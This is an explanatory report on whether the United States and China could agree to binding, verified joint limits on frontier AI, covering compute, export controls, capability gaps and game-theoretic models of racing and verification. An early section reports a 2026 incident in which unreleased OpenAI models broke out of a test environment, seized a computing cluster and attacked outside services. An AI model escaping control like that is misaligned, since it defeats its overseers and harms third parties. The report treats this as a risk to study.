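# Whether the United States and China could accept binding joint limits on AI

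## What a joint AI regime would be and where the two countries stand

A joint AI regime is an agreement in which the United States and China would both accept the same kind of binding limits on artificial intelligence (AI) and some means of checking and enforcing them. The two countries lead the world in developing advanced AI. As of December 2026 they have no such agreement, although AI was on the agenda when their presidents met that year.

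Most proposed limits concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. (The Trump administration has officially called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026; the technology is the same.) A model is a program with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the program and adjusts the numbers until it performs well. Training takes the computing power, or compute, of tens of thousands of specialised chips, and running the finished model for users takes compute too. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes most past gains in ability to the use of more compute. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns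 for tighter limits on their chip supply, but few people in the field dispute it.

Some developers keep a model's weights secret and sell access to it, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can never recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models this way, though Anthropic sees signs that they now withhold the best ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Models not far below the frontier would therefore already be publicly available when any agreement took effect.

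The danger that most often motivates talk of joint limits is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a small early example in July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP expects the danger to grow if models improve faster than the methods for monitoring them. That could happen through automated AI research, in which AI systems design, code and test their successors. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this research will be fully automated by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

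### From talks to a verified halt

An obligation is binding here when a government has accepted it and cannot drop it without consequences. It is joint when both governments accept the same kind of limit as part of one bargain. Many useful arrangements have only one of these properties, or neither. The table lists arrangements from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | What the two governments would do | Binding? | Joint limits? |
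|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Meet and compare views of the risks | No | No |
| Incident hotline | Warn each other of dangerous events over an agreed channel | Possibly, but only as a duty to communicate | No |
| Parallel measures | Take steps for their own reasons and report them to each other | No | No, even if the steps happen to match |
| Agreed red lines | Renounce particular uses or abilities of AI | Only if the text creates obligations | Yes |
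| Cap on training or on automated AI research | Stay below the same ceiling | Yes, if a treaty or equivalent sets it | Yes |
| Verified halt | Stop frontier development and check that the other has stopped | Yes | Yes |

Only some of the agreements in the red-lines row would amount to a joint regime. In 2024 the two governments drew a red line by agreeing that a human, and never an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement came with no inspections or penalties. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, calls it sensible but doubts that it is a template for harder agreements. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published in 2026 before the Beijing summit, he writes that nuclear command is probably the only military field in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI.

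The same article shows how little talks, the weakest arrangement, can achieve. The two governments held their only official AI safety dialogue under Biden, also in 2024. The American side sent technical experts with a list of shared risks, while the Chinese side, according to McGuire, sent diplomats who complained about chip restrictions. This is one participant's account, but it fits the general point that talks do not oblige either government to act.

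A cap could apply to training or to automated AI research. A cap on training could set a maximum amount of compute for any single training run, which can be tied to physical things such as chips, buildings and electricity. Automated AI research is harder to cap because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. IFP has developed a version of a cap on automated research that it calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Regulators would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move staff and chips to other work, either spreading the use of existing models or making further automation safer. AI could still advance much faster under this scheme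 than it does today. IFP asks Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification, the methods by which each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Such guidelines would be a step towards a binding cap.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Companies can also slow down on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The table omits this delay because Anthropic chose it and can end it, and no Chinese developer has to do anything in return.

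### Export controls and the division of compute

The United States already limits Chinese AI without China's agreement, through export controls that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls keep finished chips from Chinese buyers and slow China's efforts to make its own.

Epoch AI traced the second effect in a September 2026 study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so Huawei's manufacturer fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, the American market leader. China also produces too little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have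 the same theoretical computing power. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even that output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

McGuire gives a lower figure for 2026, with Chinese production equal to about 2 percent of the computing power of US firms. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, while Google and Amazon also make AI chips in large numbers.

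Production figures, however, understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, because they also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its findings, reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That estimate is based on customs and production records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and gives Chinese companies a lower share, just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity those companies rent abroad.

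Smuggling could explain much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 5 percent share is roughly a million H100-equivalents by the group's figures, so adding the smuggled chips would raise it to about 8 percent. On any of these estimates, the American side has several times as much computing power as China.

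The controls have gaps and keep changing. According to McGuire, Chinese firms get around them by buying some American chips legally, renting others through cloud services, smuggling more through third countries and using American tools to make their own. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for China. Policy had tightened again by late November 2026, when the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Washington's latest restrictions threatened further delays for Chinese developers.

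### How many months China is behind

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many separate tests. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure a few months later. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind American models. CAISI uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that equals one half when ability equals difficulty. The lag is roughly the time since an American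 model first showed the same ability. For V4 Pro, that model was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of mathematics contest problems. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer can tune a model to well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident, but cannot easily do so for hidden ones, which helps to explain the difference. CAISI is part of the US government, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results.

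McGuire also uses the figure of eight months for the US lead. Amodei writes that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", which is an upper limit on the usual lead and is consistent with a smaller one.

Some estimates are much lower. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, and cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind in performance. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent gap in March 2026 and called the difference "effectively closed". But a gap of a few percent can amount to months of progress. In early 2026, the four-month gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or about 5 percent, on a scale where the leaders score somewhat above 150.

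The lowest figure, a couple of weeks, comes from the headline of a trade-news item, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, which followed the Beijing company's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The item reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked K3 behind only the two newest American models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, places K3's hacking skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

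So the size of the gap between the two countries depends on the date, the skill and who picked the test. Estimates also cover only models that outsiders can examine, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The best-supported figure for the first half of 2026 is seven or eight months. Since then, the gap in general tasks may well have shrunk, while a larger one may remain in some of the abilities that worry governments most.

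For an agreement, though, today's lag may matter less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the derived part is large, a slower American frontier would slow its followers too, and a pause would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. There is some evidence of dependence. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and The Business Times reports that it expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Nobody has yet produced a good estimate of the homegrown part.

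### The two fears

Two fears stand in the way of a joint regime. The fear of losing is the fear that the rival will gain a lasting advantage. It exists with or without an agreement, and automated AI research makes it stronger, because a country with better models could use them to build the next ones faster and stay ahead permanently. The fear of being cheated is the fear that one side will hold back while the other does not, and it arises only once a limit is in force or on offer. The extreme case is breakout, in which one side leaves or secretly breaks an agreement and gains a decisive lead before the other can respond.

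The estimates of lag and compute give a rough sense of how much each country could gain by cheating. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to stop development. If the United States keeps its word, China would need about eight months of undetected work at its present pace to catch up, and longer if that pace depends on American models. Secret work by the United States would be dangerous because, if it has seven times China's compute, it could use a small fraction of it and still move as fast as China's whole industry.

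An honest deal could also leave one side feeling it had lost. A halt that froze current AI abilities would keep China in second place. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse real limits as long as it believes it can catch up, so he would widen the American lead first. An agreement that enforced a tie would require the United States to give up the prospect of winning.

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the two governments could get past this. Game theory can show when restraint is in a country's interest, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows. The history of arms agreements shows what distrustful rivals have signed, kept and broken, though mostly for weapons that were easier to count than software. What the two governments said and did up to December 2026 suggests what they want now, though either may be bluffing. Technical studies of verification examine how much cheating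 inspectors or satellites could catch, and how soon. The fifth kind comes from polls of the public and of experts, and from exercises in which people play one of the two governments in an AI crisis.

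## What game theory says about the fear of losing and the fear of being cheated

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. An analyst lists the players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Most arguments about AI limits rest on one of two simple games in which two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision.

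In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better move whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else is about to. Players in both games fear being cheated, but in the prisoner's dilemma they are also tempted by the chance to win.

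*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the two games to explain why states that would happily leave things as they are still arm against each other. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The officer who wrote the memorandum favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

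In Jervis's account, the main driver of the dilemma is the loss a state suffers when it cooperates and its rival does not. A state that can absorb such a loss can wait and see what its rival does. Inspection helps, and so does splitting one large bargain into many small ones, because then no single betrayal does much damage. Conditions are best when being cheated would do a state little harm compared with the collapse of the deal. Breakout is dangerous because it could make a single betrayal so damaging that the cheated country gets no second chance.

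### When restraint pays

Suppose that joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 5, racing together 2, and restraint alone 0. Suppose also that racing by anyone exposes both countries to loss of control, at an expected cost of d (the chance of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do). One country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 − d |
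| **Race** | 5 − d | 2 − d |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint has an expected payoff of 4p − (1 − p)d. Racing has an expected payoff of p(5 − d) + (1 − p)(2 − d), which simplifies to 3p + 2 − d. Restraint is the better choice when p(1 + d) is greater than 2, or

p > 2/(1 + d).

When d = 0, the condition requires a probability above 2, which is impossible, so restraint is never the better choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma and remains one until d reaches 1. When d is above 1, joint restraint is better for a country than racing alone, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At d = 2, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. At d = 3, a chance above one half is enough.

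The threshold never falls to zero, however large d grows. A country that is certain its rival will race faces the danger whatever it does. It gets 2 − d by racing and 0 − d by holding back, so racing is better by 2 whatever the size of d. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this result to argue that if the disaster would strike both sides whoever causes it, the fear of coming second leads both to race.

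The cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger, which is doubtful. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably leave less time for research on keeping AI under control, draw money and people away from it, and encourage secrecy. If a second racer raises the harm to each side by x, the threshold falls to (2 − x)/(1 + d − x), for d above 1 and x below 2. With d = 2 and x = 1, it drops from two thirds to one half. Once x exceeds 2, a country should hold back even if it is sure its rival is racing, because the added danger would outweigh the benefit of joining in.

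Modellers disagree about how much danger a second racing country adds, and nobody has data that would settle the question. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if one country races and 40 percent if both do. In other models, including two described below, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a rival some months behind adds none until it takes the lead.

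### How fast a cheat must be caught

A treaty lasts longer than one move, and the prospect of future cooperation can keep countries honest even in a pure prisoner's dilemma. Go back to the original payoffs, with d = 0, and let each month be a round. The discount factor δ is the weight a government gives to a payoff one month away compared with the same payoff today. A government that complies for ever receives 4/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets 5 a month until the other side finds out after k months and ends the deal, and 2 a month from then on. Compliance is at least as good when

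δᵏ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

The deal survives a detection lag of up to about 10 months at a monthly discount factor of 0.9, and up to about 5 months at 0.8. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the general condition that the discount rate multiplied by the lag must stay below a limit set by the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, that limit is the natural logarithm of 3.

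Both discount factors describe very impatient governments. At 0.9 a month, a benefit a year away is worth 28 percent of the same benefit today. A government with a monthly factor of 0.99 would keep the deal even if its rival needed nine years to notice a violation. It is hard to believe that slow detection would matter so little for AI. The formula gives this result because it assumes that the victim, after discovering the violation, can return to an even race and hold the cheat to a payoff of 2 a month from then on.

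If breakout is decisive before anyone detects it, that punishment never comes. The cheater gets 5 in every round, compared with 4 for complying, so even a patient state does better by cheating. The incentive to comply then depends on the probability q that the victim detects the cheating while it can still respond. Cheating is no better than complying if 2q + 5(1 − q) is at most 4, so q must be at least one third. But a decisive lead might be worth far more than 5. If it were worth 20, q would have to be at least eight ninths.

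Gan models how this problem worsens as a pause goes on. Two countries pause, one of them six months behind, while both continue safety research and install more chips. In this scenario, which is fitted to forecasters' assumptions and not to measurements, the follower had been getting 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. The leader's pause cuts off those ideas, so the follower would at first need 12 months of secret work to close the six-month gap. As chips accumulate, that time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 after two. Inspectors must therefore find violations sooner, which costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the deal. In the main example, the deal becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the deal unsustainable from the start.

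Deterrence in this example needs only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time, close to the one third above. But at that rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes during a three-year pause still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first. The deal's life is limited only because the stock of chips keeps growing, so a deal that also limited new chips should last longer.

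One practical response is to set the limit well short of the dangerous ability. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on early signs that would trigger a slowdown or halt in specified work, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself. If one country violated the limit at that stage and the violation was spotted quickly, the other would have more time to respond.

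### Agreeing on the terms

So far we have assumed that there is only one deal to accept or reject. Real negotiators have many to choose from, and Fearon argues that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, the parties must first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. A government that cares about the distant future is easier to hold to a deal, but it also has more reason to hold out for a better one, since the terms will matter to it for longer.

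Fearon models the bargaining as a contest of endurance in which each side waits for the other to give way. In one example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The average wait is one year in the slowest equilibrium (an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). By the same formula, the wait would be two years if leaders discounted by only 5 percent. AI's abilities change within months, so a delay of a year or two could make the terms obsolete before anyone signs.

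The model also implies that governments will not bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. They will hold vague talks, discuss how monitoring might become possible, or do nothing. An absence of serious negotiation is therefore weak evidence that two governments see no shared interest, because they may see one but doubt that inspections would work. Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms gains more by breaking them. This matters when one country leads and the other would have to accept second place.

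An older dispute is over whether states care about their own gains or about the gap between theirs and a rival's. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed that a state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction w of the amount by which its partner does better. In the worked example, this changes the threshold for restraint to (2 + 5w)/(1 + d). Even a mild concern about the gap, such as w = 0.2, has a large effect. When d = 3, a country needs 75 percent confidence in its rival instead of 50, and when d = 2 restraint never pays. In the repeated game, the tolerable detection lag at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from about ten months to six and a half.

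Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, answered in 1991 that such concerns fade quickly when several states of similar weight take part, because a state that refuses a deal may fall behind those that accept. But the United States and China come close to the two-player case, in which Snidal agreed that these concerns matter. Fearon objects to Grieco's evidence, which came from trade talks between the United States and the European Community. Those governments bargained hard over shares of the gains but showed little sign of fearing military threats or economic extortion by a partner the deal had enriched. By Fearon's definition, a relative-gains problem exists only if every possible division leaves some state with that fear. The fear of losing the AI race fits this definition better than worries about trade barriers do.

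### Showing good faith

The threshold depends on p, which depends partly on what kind of rival a country faces. A government that fears losing control of AI is playing a stag hunt, while one that dismisses the danger is playing a prisoner's dilemma, and both have reason to say they are afraid. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a state can make itself believed through a costly signal, a gesture that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not find worthwhile.

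The example shows how large the gesture must be. For a rival with d = 3, moving from a joint race to joint restraint raises its payoff from −1 (2 − 3) to 4, a gain of 5. A rival with d = 0 that wins trust and then races alone raises its payoff from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. A gesture that lowers the rival's payoff by more than 3 but less than 5 therefore separates the two, because only the first would still gain by making it. Both would make a declaration, since it lowers their payoffs by almost nothing.

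This stops working when the prize is very large. If racing alone were worth 20 to the untrustworthy rival, it would give up as much as 18 for the chance, while the honest rival would still gain only 5 from a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related case: whether the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a state would act once nobody could punish it. Another is that governments change, so even a sincere promise may not bind the next president, a point Jervis had already made about leaders and their successors. Patell and Guest find credible promises difficult if the United States is certain to gain such power alone. They are more hopeful where adversaries are unsure whether the power is attainable or whether Washington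 would abuse it, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Trust would matter less if each side could monitor the other. With good enough monitoring, the victim responds to cheating at once and the cheater gains no head start. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore argue that the fear of cheating does not fully explain why arms agreements are scarce. A state can always prove its compliance by opening its territory, so a full explanation must also account for why states so often refuse to do so.

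In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Monitoring has to be intrusive enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where bases are weak or what else is in the building, which would help the monitoring state in a conflict. Beyond some level of openness, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. So no deal is possible if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating is higher than the maximum the first state can safely allow. Without this side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

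Iraq after 1991 is their most vivid example. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow it. This secrecy then convinced the United States that Iraq had something to hide.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods. They contrast warships, which others can count from outside, with cyber weapons. AI falls between the two because training takes large sites, but an inspector who could tell customer work from forbidden experiments might also learn how the models work or what the armed forces do with them. Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses, so the 18.9-month figure excludes this security risk. Including it would make the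 deal harder to sustain.

### Models of the AI race

The first influential formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, appeared in a journal in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

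Suppose everyone knows that the best team leads by Δ and that it sets its safety, the chance that its AI avoids disaster, at s. To win, the second team must set its own safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. Accepting defeat gives it (1 − e)s, where e measures the enmity between the teams. It accepts defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can't exceed that level of safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the winner's AI ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.4, the figure is 50 percent. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous, and extra teams usually increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know one another's progress.

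Later models changed the assumptions one at a time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. That assumption fits a failed product better than a loss of control that harms everyone. According to a summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that when an industry with a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of those resources go towards speed.

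*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to states. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model assumes that a catastrophe may do more harm than victory is worth, which produces a stag hunt over part of the range. Both states race if the harm is small, and both pause without a treaty if it is very large. Between these extremes lie the stag hunt, where each pauses if it trusts the other to do so, and a zone where the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, makes a pause easier to sustain. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model does not assume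 their conclusion and leaves open which zone the world is in.

In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, players watch and react to each other over time. The players are firms, though both papers suggest that the results may extend to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint pacing from an even start is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are self-sustaining, and at high risk, only pacing is. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before the other firm responds.

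That seems to contradict the earlier finding that knowledge of a rival is dangerous, but the models differ in timing. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, but only if they can see it. In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both stopping and racing are possible, and a partial improvement in detection can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Only fast detection restores the incentive to stop at once.

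Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the more evenly matched two rivals are, the more they should want a truce, since each has a real chance of losing everything. Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level. These claims can both be true, because a close race raises the value of an enforceable deal but also makes an unenforced one more likely to break down.

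### Where the payoffs come from

None of these models contains a measured payoff. Gan admits that there is no evidence for the values given to national survival and strategic control. The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. Fearon complained in 1998 that most of the argument in small games goes into deciding what the players want. The worked example has the same weakness. Moving d from 1 to 3 changes the advice from "never restrain" to "restrain if the rival is more likely than not to do so", and nobody can estimate d that precisely.

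Even the order of the payoffs is uncertain. Every deal discussed here depends on both governments preferring joint restraint to a joint race. If one of them prefers the race, perhaps because it expects to win or catch up, the game is what theorists call deadlock, and better inspections would not produce an agreement. The choice also depends on what leaders believe d to be, whatever the true danger, and the ministries, companies and officials involved in each government's decisions may disagree. Mathematics cannot supply that number, and the closest thing to evidence is what leaders in Washington and Beijing have said about losing control of AI and what they have been willing to give up because of it.

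## When the side that is behind would accept an enforced tie

A country that expects to lose a race has good reason to accept an enforced tie, in which an agreement stops either side from winning. Scott Alexander applies this reasoning to China in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed deal between the United States and China. Alexander writes that China is losing, and so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". If this is right, China could agree to a deal because it fears losing, but the United States could refuse because it would have to give up a race it expects to win.

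### How much there is to share

Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a country, and that losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability r. Otherwise one side wins, and a country's chance of being that side is q. Racing is then worth (1 − r)q to that country. If r is 0.2, and q is 0.75 for the United States and 0.25 for China, racing is worth 0.6 to the United States and 0.2 to China.

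A deal that prevents the catastrophe leaves the whole prize for the two countries to divide. An even split gives each of them 0.5. Compared with racing, China gains 0.3 and should accept, while the United States loses 0.1 and should refuse. Any split that gives the United States between 0.6 and 0.8, such as 0.65 to 0.35, is better than racing for both.

Whatever q is, the two race values add up to 1 − r. The deal is worth 1, so the gain to be shared is always r. The size of the lead affects how much each side can demand, but in this example the two sides gain from a deal only because the race is dangerous. Political scientists reason about war in much the same way. Because fighting destroys things, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division the war would have produced, and the puzzle is why they so often fail to do so.

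No real deal would remove all the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the plan Alexander describes. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments carry the plan out. A deal with that much remaining risk would be worth 0.85 in total, which would shrink the gain in the example from 0.2 to 0.05. Kokotajlo still favours the deal because he thinks the race is far more dangerous than the example assumes.

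The example also treats a guaranteed half of the prize as half as good as the whole. A cautious government might value that half at 0.7 of the whole, since a race could leave the government with nothing. Even the leader would then prefer an even split to a race worth 0.6.

In practice, the two governments could divide the prize by dividing computing power. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the shares in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent. By 2040 they have 35 and 20 percent, and other countries have the rest. The United States' share of the two countries' combined compute falls from 91 percent to 64 percent, and the resulting 64 to 36 split is close to the one that works in the example.

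### When both sides expect to win

So far we have assumed that the two governments agree on the odds. Now suppose each puts its own chance of winning at 0.6. They can't both be right, but each values the race at 0.6(1 − r), so together they want 1.2(1 − r). No split can satisfy both unless r exceeds 1/6. This mutual optimism can prevent a deal even when both sides know that racing is dangerous.

| Own chance of winning (US, China) | r | Race worth to US | Race worth to China | Gain to share | US share that satisfies both |
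|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | None | None |
| 0.75, 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | None | None that leaves either better off |

Mutual optimism could easily arise because published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, so officials on either side can find a figure that suits them. Better information would help, but each government has reasons to hide its best models or exaggerate what they can do.

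Disagreement about the danger is less of an obstacle to agreement. If Washington saw no risk, it would value the race at 0.75. Beijing, still believing in a 20 percent risk, would value it at 0.2, so the two sides would still have a combined gain of 0.05 from agreeing not to race.

### Widening the lead first

McGuire thinks China will accept real limits only when it is far behind and afraid of how the United States would respond to cheating. He thinks neither condition holds now, and that China uses safety talks to seek American technology. He sees three options for the United States. It could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope China then keeps its word. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every gap in the export controls so that the American lead grows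 to 18 or 24 months.

He calls the last course the only responsible one. Talks could continue meanwhile, but only about safety, and export controls would not be negotiable. McGuire expects that a China facing a wide and growing gap would welcome even modest limits on American AI. It would have little leverage over the terms, and it would comply for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls, and hopes that democracies will secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race.

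In the table, raising the American chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.9 cuts the least that China would accept from 0.2 to 0.08. But it also raises the least that the United States would accept from 0.6 to 0.72, so the gain to be shared stays at 0.2. If the two sides already agree on the odds, maximum pressure therefore gets Washington better terms without making a deal more likely. Pressure can make a deal more likely where they disagree. In the last row, China overrates its chances, and a deal offers no gain to share. A deal would become possible if tighter controls convinced Beijing that its true chance was 0.1.

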